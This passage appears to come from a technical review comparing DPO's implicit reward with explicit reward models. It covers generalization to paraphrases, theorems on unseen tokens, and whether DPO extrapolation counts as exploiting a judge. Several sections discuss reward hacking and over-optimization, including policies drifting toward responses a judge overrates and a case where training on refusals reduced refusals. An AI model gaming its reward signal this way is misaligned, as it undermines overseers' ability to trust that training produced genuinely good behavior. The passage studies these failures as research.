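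An explicit reward model reads the prompt and the whole response, which gives a list of numbers called a hidden representation, $h_{x,y}$. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers, $\langle u,h_{x,y}\rangle$, with weights $u$ that the model learns from the pairs. Suppose training takes one small step on a pair and changes only these weights. The score of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ then changes in proportion to

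$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

A new response's score goes up if its hidden representation is more closely aligned with the winner's than with the loser's. The words affect the score only through these representations, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A rewording of the winner can therefore go up in score even if the two share no words.

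The corresponding formula for an implicit reward builds on Razin's earlier work on likelihood displacement. It compares every position in the new response with every position in the winner and the loser. Each comparison multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient that depends on the tokens that come next. The coefficient is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ, minus each token's probability in the other token's context, plus the dot product of the two contexts' next-token probability distributions.

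Suppose that in two similar contexts the model gives "agree" and "concur" a 40% chance each and spreads the rest thinly over other words. If the winner continues with "agree", the coefficient is about 0.52 for a new response that also continues with "agree" and −0.48 for one that continues with "concur". Because the probabilities must sum to 1, making one synonym more likely can make the other less likely. The comparisons with the loser have the opposite sign, so a rewording of the loser can gain implicit reward.

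### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove a stark version of this result, their Theorem 2, under three main assumptions:

- training leaves the hidden representations fixed and changes only the last layer, which consists of the weights $u$ in the explicit model and of one vector per token in the language model;
- every response in the training pairs is a single token;
- both kinds of model are able to rank all the training pairs correctly.

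If the learning rate is small enough, gradient descent eventually brings both models to 100% accuracy on the training pairs. On test pairs of single-token responses that never appeared in the training pairs, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50% throughout training, whatever the hidden representations are. The explicit model eventually ranks a test pair correctly if the $u$ that separates the training winners from the training losers by the widest margin also ranks it correctly.

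The 50% follows from how the last layer works. Training on a preference for "good" over "bad" changes only the vectors for those two tokens. The probabilities of "great" and "awful" change only because all the probabilities must add up to one, which multiplies both by the same factor. Both tokens started with an implicit reward of zero, so they remain tied, and the accuracy measure counts a tie as half right. An explicit reward model can rank "great" above "awful" if the language model's representations place "great" on the same side as "good".

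The theorem depends heavily on its assumption that representations stay fixed. In the one-token experiments on likelihood displacement, training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely because the update moved the vector for the preceding text. In a real model, the implicit rewards of unseen tokens can therefore come to differ, and the resulting ranking may be right or wrong. The explicit model's guarantee also depends on the quality of its representations. A model that represented "awful" as similar to "good" would rank the test pair incorrectly.

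The theorem is about new wording in responses rather than new prompts. Im and Li had proved, under similar conditions, that an implicit reward can generalize well to unseen prompts if the possible responses are the same as in training. Razin and colleagues consider unseen responses the more realistic case.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The experiments dropped the theorem's restrictions by training all the parameters and using longer responses. In the simplest one, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that expressed agreement and four that expressed disagreement, and always labeled the agreeing ones as preferred. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, then tested them on the original responses and on paraphrases.

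Both versions ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only 2% accurate. Chance would be about 50%, so training had reversed the implicit models' preference on the paraphrases, as the negative coefficients for synonyms would suggest. With only eight fixed responses, though, a model can fit every pair by learning exact phrases, which would be much harder on a varied dataset.

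A second set of experiments used ordinary preference data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For general chat, Razin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a large public set of preference pairs. They tested on held-out pairs, on versions of those pairs that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and on math and code. They also trained on a set of math problems and tested on different math data, chat, and code.

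| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit model's accuracy | Implicit reward's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | held-out math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | another math dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

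Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes in wording. The math results strongly support this, since the implicit reward's accuracy fell from near perfect to near chance on problems from another source. However, the two datasets may differ in more than wording.

The chat results are less clear. The explicit models were more accurate than the implicit ones on reworded responses, but rewording lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, against 4.4 for the implicit models, and shrank their lead from 10.6 points to 6.3. Paraphrasing and translation therefore did not cause most of the gap. Razin and colleagues argue that held-out chat itself tests new wording, because its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but not in exact wording. That is plausible, but the same gap could arise if the implicit models had learned less from the pairs.

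Experiments ruled out some other explanations for the implicit reward's weakness. An implicit reward adds up scores from every position in a response, while an explicit reward model usually bases its score on only the last position. But explicit models trained on all positions didn't show the same weakness. Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward didn't close the gap with explicit models either.

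The results on new subjects go against any general claim that implicit rewards extrapolate worse than explicit reward models. After training on chat, implicit rewards were 9.9 points more accurate than explicit models on math and code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work. After training on math, the two did about equally well on chat and code because neither did much better than guessing.

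### Evidence from other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already made a similar comparison with three models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained explicit and implicit versions on one of three preference datasets and tested each on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit version won 52% of the comparisons on the held-out pairs, practically a tie, and more than 90% on the other datasets. The differences were mostly small. The implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average when the data changed, and 7% at worst.

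Two more controlled tests changed the prompts and the responses separately. In the first, Lin and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same people had labeled, so the judge stayed the same. In the second, they kept the original kind of prompt but took new responses from two versions of Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4 as the judge. The explicit model did better in both tests.

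Both studies found that explicit reward models usually rank unfamiliar responses better than implicit ones, but their results differ on when this happens. On held-out chat, Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points, while Lin and colleagues found almost none. Training may explain some of this difference, since Lin and colleagues trained the implicit models for two passes through the data and the explicit ones for only one.

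The two studies also got different results on new subjects. The explicit model did better when the subject changed from Reddit posts to news, but the implicit one did better when it changed from chat to math and code. Good summaries of news articles and Reddit posts have much in common, while correctness matters far more in math than in most chat. An explicit model may have learned features of good chat that mislead it on math problems, but neither study tested this explanation, so the implicit model's advantage on math and code remains unexplained.

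A larger comparison agrees with most of these results. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalize across different preferences, reports an average score of 55.4 for the implicit reward of Tulu 3, a DPO-trained model built on Llama-3.1-8B. An explicit reward model built on the same Llama model scored 68.0. The two learned from different data, so the 12.6-point gap can't be attributed to the form of the reward.

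### Ranking responses and writing them

All these accuracy figures come from responses that someone chose for a test, so they don't measure what the policy will write. An implicit reward can be very accurate even if the policy never writes a good response.

Razin and colleagues showed this with the puzzle of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be hard. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but the model generated no correct routes when used as a policy.

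The implicit reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability, so a response that started out very unlikely can score highly and still be very unlikely. Razin and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that an implicit reward can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct responses has grown by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. If the starting model gave a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model might still give one only once in about 45 million attempts.

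The paper uses this result to reject a common explanation for why implicit rewards are weak, which is that learning to rank good answers requires learning to write them, a harder task. The result also means that high ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee that a DPO-trained policy writes good answers.

The opposite problem is that a policy can write something bad very often without much effect on the accuracy of its implicit reward. Suppose the reference gives a certain kind of bad response once in 10,000 attempts and the trained policy gives it half the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit reward would seriously overrate those responses, giving them an average of roughly 0.85. As with the judges of math answers, an accuracy test could easily miss this, because 2,000 pairs sampled from the reference would probably include no such response.

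Accuracy also ignores how far apart two scores are. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can rank every pair identically but lead to different policies, because a policy trained with a KL penalty responds to the scores themselves. With $\beta=0.1$, if the preferred response leads by 0.01 or 0.5 in implicit reward, this corresponds to a 1.1-fold or a 148-fold change in the odds, but an accuracy test counts either lead as one correct ranking.

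Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the quality of the policy's summaries. For DPO, accuracy had little or no relationship with how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones. For IPO, the relationship was weak and disappeared among models of the same size. It came entirely from larger models both ranking pairs more accurately and writing better summaries.

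The same gap exists for reward models that write out their verdicts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes policies that learn to write stories through online DPO. It warns that a reward model's agreement with labels on a fixed set of stories does not show that its preferences will be reliable on stories the policy writes later. The paper studies an external judge, so it does not measure DPO's implicit reward.

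A direct test would have the original judge evaluate responses from a DPO-trained policy and compare those verdicts with the implicit reward. The existing studies each cover part of this. The length regressions used the policy's own responses but compared the implicit reward with length, not with a judge's verdicts. The accuracy tests compared the implicit reward with verdicts, but on responses that other models or people had written.

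Lin and colleagues came closest with an experiment on iterative DPO. They first trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO. They then ran two more rounds on new prompts, labeling new responses with either an explicit reward model or the DPO-trained policy's implicit reward. They measured progress by the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Reward used for new labels | Before DPO | After first DPO run | After one more round | After two more rounds |
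|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The implicit reward added 1.0 percentage point over two rounds, so its scores on new responses were probably somewhat useful, but the explicit model trained on the same original pairs added 3.8. The result comes from one small model and doesn't show which responses the implicit reward misjudged.

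None of the controlled comparisons used a model larger than 8 billion parameters, which limits all of this evidence. Rafailov and colleagues' regressions suggest that larger models depend less on length when they extrapolate, but no one has shown that they also depend less on exact wording.

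## Whether extrapolation is a separate way of exploiting a judge

DPO-trained policies can go wrong on responses that no judge has evaluated. This suggests that DPO has its own way of exploiting a judge, separate from the search that online RL performs. The argument runs as follows:

1. DPO can make a response more likely even though the judge never scored it.
2. No query to the judge led training to that response.
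3. So the cause is not a judge error that a search found.

If this is right, extrapolation is a separate way that training on a judge's verdicts can go wrong, without exploiting any of the judge's errors.

Good evidence supports the claim that DPO favors unscored responses. Small networks trained on one pair moved probability to sequences outside it, and dialogue models doubled the length of their answers. The premise that DPO doesn't query the judge also holds when it trains on a single batch of pairs, apart from any scoring used to build the pairs or choose a checkpoint. But the premise holds for much online RL too, since RL against a frozen reward model sends no queries to the people who labeled the pairs. The lack of new verdicts from the original judge therefore doesn't distinguish DPO from this kind of RL.

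The last step is right that no search found the error, since none took place. But the judge may still have contributed to it, because a policy can learn a judge's bias from the preference pairs and apply it to responses the judge never saw.

### One policy and two judges

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, of 100, 200 and 400 words. The judge compares only the two shorter ones and prefers the 200-word response by a margin of 1. The model has learned to score by length, so it scores the 400-word response higher still.

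| | 100 words | 200 words | 400 words (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score learned from the labels | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Score from a judge who overrates length | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Score from an accurate judge | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the reference gives the three responses equal probability and $\beta=1$, the best policy for the learned score writes the 400-word response 84% of the time. Both judges would have supplied the same labels and so led to the same policy. The learned score's error on the 400-word response is entirely judge error if the judge overrates length, and entirely fitting error if the judge is accurate. Neither the pairs nor the policy shows which kind of error it is, so someone has to ask the judge about the 400-word response to find out.

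The judge's approval alone doesn't show that the judge caused the drift. The labels in the example are correct, so the accurate judge would have produced the same labels and the same drift. A judge's bias contributes to the policy's behavior only if it changed some of the labels in the pairs.

### Drift that the judge would approve

The experiment in which a judge's preference for cats passed to a model through lists of numbers is a nearly pure case of a bias extending beyond the data. The bias determined the labels, and a judge with that bias would presumably approve of the trained model's preference for cats.

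The evidence on length is less clear, because the labelers in Park and colleagues' dialogue data never judged the policies' much longer answers. GPT-4 did compare the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. In one run, answers nearly doubled in length early on, and the win rate peaked at that point. Answers then kept getting longer without any improvement in the win rate. A run with the length penalty ended with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long.

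Park and colleagues suspect that the early gain came from GPT-4's bias toward long answers. If so, a judge can favor the first increases in length but not later ones. The same tendency to lengthen answers could then count as a judge error at 150 words and a fitting error at 400.

### Drift that the judge would reject

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes drift that a judge would clearly reject. The researchers trained one model with DPO and another with GRPO, varied $\beta$ from 0 to 1, and measured how often the outputs followed a required format on unfamiliar requests. With a low $\beta$, DPO led to serious format failures, which they attribute to DPO not supervising responses outside the pairs. In the GRPO runs, any invalid output immediately received a reward of −1.

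Another example is the safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which training on refusals made a model refuse less often. Calling this exploitation of the judge would be odd, because the judge would have rated the result poorly.

Scoring new responses with the judge would correct this kind of drift, because the bad responses would get low scores. If the judge overrated the new responses, scoring them would make the drift worse, because each high score would reinforce the error. Online RL can therefore be safer or riskier than DPO, depending on how the judge scores the responses that DPO drifts toward.

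### Errors that a reward model shares

RL with a reward model corrects the drift only if the reward model scores the new responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does. In Xu and colleagues' small simulation, the reward model was not always more accurate, because it also overrated some unseen responses. When the reward model makes the same error as DPO's implicit reward, DPO and RL differ only in how the error reaches the policy. The original judge may or may not make that error too, since a reward model can copy the judge's bias or add a mistake of its own.

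Other errors are specific to one type of model. In Razin and colleagues' simplest test, for example, the implicit reward models failed on paraphrases but the explicit ones did not, so RL against those explicit models could not have exploited that error.

### Similar, distinct or the same in a different manner

Researchers have described the relationship between the two problems in three ways. Park and colleagues write that DPO's growing length is "similarly driven by out-of-distribution exploitation", as in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues write that the causes in DPO and RLHF "may be distinct". Xu and colleagues hold that DPO suffers from the same misspecification "in a different manner". Park, Rafailov and Chelsea Finn worked on both of the first two papers, so these views don't belong to three rival camps.

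Park and colleagues argue that a DPO-trained policy is the best policy for its own implicit reward, so any exploitation must come from that reward. The premise is true of every policy, because the implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities. Even a model damaged by random changes to its weights would be the best policy for its own implicit reward. The argument lets researchers describe any bad behavior as a mistake in a score, but it doesn't show that DPO and RLHF make the mistake for the same reason.

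Rafailov and colleagues give two standard explanations for why quality falls in RLHF. One is that RL keeps querying the reward model on responses unlike its training data, where its scores can be wrong. The other is that the reward model has learned accidental correlations, such as a link between length and quality. DPO makes no such queries, so they think quality may fall for a different reason in DPO, and they point to the many policies that fit the preference pairs equally well. But DPO can learn accidental correlations just as a reward model can, so only the first explanation distinguishes the two methods.

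They also found that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to RL describes DPO well, with GPT-4's win rates in place of reward scores. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fits about equally well. Because the data don't distinguish between the two curves, we can't infer much from them about why quality declines, or whether the cause is the same in DPO and RL.

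Xu and colleagues trace the problem in both methods to preference pairs that cover too few of the possible responses. In RLHF, the error starts in the reward model, and the KL penalty on the policy's own samples can limit its effect when the policy is trained. DPO trains the error directly into the policy. This account fits the evidence best, although DPO can also fail for other reasons.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

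*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that DPO and RL with a reward model have the same solutions under certain conditions:

- The reward model can represent exactly the scores that the policies can have as implicit rewards.
- Both methods optimize exactly.
- The policies that would fit the pairs best, if any policy at all were allowed, are among those the language model can represent.

In the proof, both methods minimize the same loss on the same pairs, over the same set of possible scores, so they find the same scores. RL then looks for the best policy for those scores under the KL penalty. The scores are the implicit reward of the policy that DPO finds, so that policy is already the best one. The proof requires a reference policy that gives every response some probability, and Xu and colleagues' three-response counterexample violates this condition.

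The result holds even if the pairs cover almost no responses, and both methods still make the same mistakes on the rest. Under these conditions, extrapolation isn't a separate way of exploiting the judge, because RL could reach any error that DPO reaches. The paper also points out that any information in a reward model was already in the pairs or the starting model. Querying the reward model shows how it extrapolates, but not which responses the judge would prefer.

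The theorem equates sets of solutions, not individual training runs. When many policies fit the pairs equally well, DPO might arrive at one and RL at another.

### When the models can't represent the answer

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when data is unlimited but the models can't represent the ideal solution.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the ideal policy | Result |
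|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both methods reach the ideal policy |
| yes | no | RL does at least as well as DPO, sometimes better |
| no | yes | DPO does at least as well as RL, sometimes better |
| no | no, and both can represent the same scores | both methods do equally well |
| no | no, and one can represent more scores than the other | either method can do better |

In these theorems, the "true reward" is whatever generated the labels, so it is the judge's score, not true quality. A method counts as better if it matches the judge's preferences more closely. If the judge is biased, the better method may reproduce the bias more faithfully.

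*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which DPO does worse than RL. Three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference gives them equal probability. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't make the first response more likely without making the second less likely. The judge has compared every pair an unlimited number of times, but almost all the comparisons were between the first and third responses.

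DPO mainly has to explain why the first response beats the third, so it raises $\theta$. This lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best one. A reward model that scores each response separately would learn all three rewards correctly, and RL would lower $\theta$. Their proof assumes a large $\beta$, but the same thing happens with $\beta=1$:

| | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Average reward |
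|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| RL with an accurate reward model | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO makes the policy worse than it was at the start, even though the judge has evaluated every response and its labels reflect the true rewards. So DPO can fail in a way that RL with a good reward model avoids. But this failure involves no judge errors or unseen responses, so it isn't evidence that DPO exploits the judge or that extrapolation causes the failure.

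### When data and training are limited

A reward model and a policy may need different amounts of data to learn the ideal solution, even if both can represent it. Shi and colleagues study a task in which a response has two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can use this sparsity to learn from less data. For a policy, the best choice of first token also depends on the token that follows. Its best parameters for the first token therefore depend on what the reference model tends to write next, and many more of the features may matter.

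With $n$ comparisons and $d$ features, $k$ of which matter, the reward model's error is at most $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ and DPO's is at least $d/n$, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. For 10,000 comparisons and 10,000 features, 10 of which matter, the bounds are about 0.1 for the reward model and 1 for DPO. In experiments with GPT-2 Large and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward learning also did better than DPO as the data became scarcer.

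*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests the match on real summaries. It fitted reward models and DPO policies to the same human labels, starting from the same model, and used DPO for the online runs as well to keep the loss the same. For those runs, the starting model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. GPT-4o preferred a 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time after offline DPO and 56.1% after online DPO with the same number of updates.

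The match therefore fails in practice. The advantage came from having a reward model score the starting model's own summaries, not from adaptive search. The starting model wrote all the new summaries in one batch, so the reward model's scores had no influence on which summaries it judged.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests that the gap between online and offline training arises because offline methods apply the KL penalty only to responses that the current policy didn't write. But in the summary experiments, the gap remained even though the online and offline versions used the same form of regularization. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* instead proposes that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model needs less data. RL then considers only policies that are optimal for such simple rewards.

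If this explanation is right, the gap should vanish when judging is no simpler than writing. It nearly vanished for two-word summaries, where a round of online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, online DPO brought no improvement. These results support the explanation, though other differences between the tasks could also have contributed.

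Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, either. *Explicit Preference Optimization* notes that early stopping and weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, can obscure the connection between DPO and RLHF. With only one label per pair, the policies that minimize the DPO loss don't depend on the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$. In practice, DPO-trained policies do resemble their reference, so something in the training process must preserve the resemblance.

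### How the answer depends on the criterion

Whether extrapolation counts as a separate way of exploiting a judge depends on what "exploiting" means. The term could require that the judge made the error, that training found the error by querying the judge, or that the judge approves of the result.

| Training and result | Main source of the error | Queries during training | Judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
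| DPO, extending a bias in the labels | judge | none | yes |
| DPO, drifting to responses the judge dislikes | fitting | none | no |
| RL on a reward model that copied the judge's bias | judge | to the reward model | yes |
| RL on a reward model with its own mistakes | fitting | to the reward model | no |

If exploiting a judge requires querying it during training, DPO never does so, and extrapolation is a different kind of problem. Rashidinejad and Tian don't follow this usage, since they apply "reward hacking" to DPO even when the judge is unbiased and a poor response won only by chance. If exploitation instead requires the judge's approval, DPO exploits its judge in some cases, but RL does too, through the same judge errors.

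Extrapolation is a separate way for an error to reach the policy, but the error still comes from either the judge or the fitting. For choosing a remedy, that source matters more than how the error reached the policy. If the judge would approve of the bad responses, developers need a better judge. If it would reject them, developers can collect its verdicts on the policy's current responses or keep the policy closer to the reference model.

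### A test that would separate the cases

A judge labels a set of pairs. Developers train one policy on the pairs with DPO. They also fit a reward model to the same pairs and train a second policy against it with RL. Both policies start from the same model. The developers then sample responses from each policy at several levels of KL divergence and keep the responses that are unlike any in the pairs. The original judge and a better judge each compare these responses with the starting model's responses to the same prompts.

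| Original judge prefers | Better judge prefers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| the new response | the new response | real improvement |
| the new response | the old response | judge error |
| the old response | the old response | fitting error |
| the old response | the new response | training improved on the judge |

The RL policy shows whether online RL produces the same errors as DPO. The reward model should also score the bad responses that DPO produced, because it might overrate them even if RL never sampled them. Finally, the better judge should relabel the original pairs for a second DPO run. If an error that the original judge approved disappears in that run, the original judge's labels caused it. If the error remains, training would have produced it anyway, and the original judge's approval of it is a coincidence.

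Nobody appears to have run the whole test, but three studies have run parts of it. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) used a preference model with 11 billion parameters to relabel a set of summaries, trained much smaller policies offline on those labels, and judged the results with the same preference model. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) added the online comparison, using a preference model fitted to the same pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* includes a similar experiment with GPT-4o as the judge.

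| Study | Labels and final verdicts from | Better judge | Online training on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generalized Preference Optimization* | 11-billion-parameter preference model | no | no |
| Tang and colleagues | "golden" preference model | no | yes |
| *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* | GPT-4o | no | yes |

The most informative results come from Tang and colleagues. On all four of their datasets, the golden model's rating of the policy rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, both online and offline. They used Gao and colleagues' setup, which rules out judge error, so the decline must come from fitting error. Both methods therefore moved toward responses that the judge would reject.

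Online training generally did better than offline training at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak, even though Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method. Neither the data's coverage of the response space nor the quality of the offline responses convincingly explained the gap. Offline training did improve when its data came from a policy close to the starting one.

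With GPT-4o as the judge, the 1.4-billion-parameter model won 56.8% of comparisons with human-written summaries after offline DPO, 58.8% after online DPO from the same starting point, and 65.2% after offline DPO followed by online DPO. These averages don't show whether the online policies wrote better summaries or summaries with more of the features that GPT-4o overrates.

The question is hard to settle mainly because there is no better judge, and the original judge can't be used to find its own errors. Mathematics problems would avoid this problem, because a language model could label the pairs and an answer key could serve as the better judge. The experiments with seeded flaws had both kinds of judge but used only online RL.
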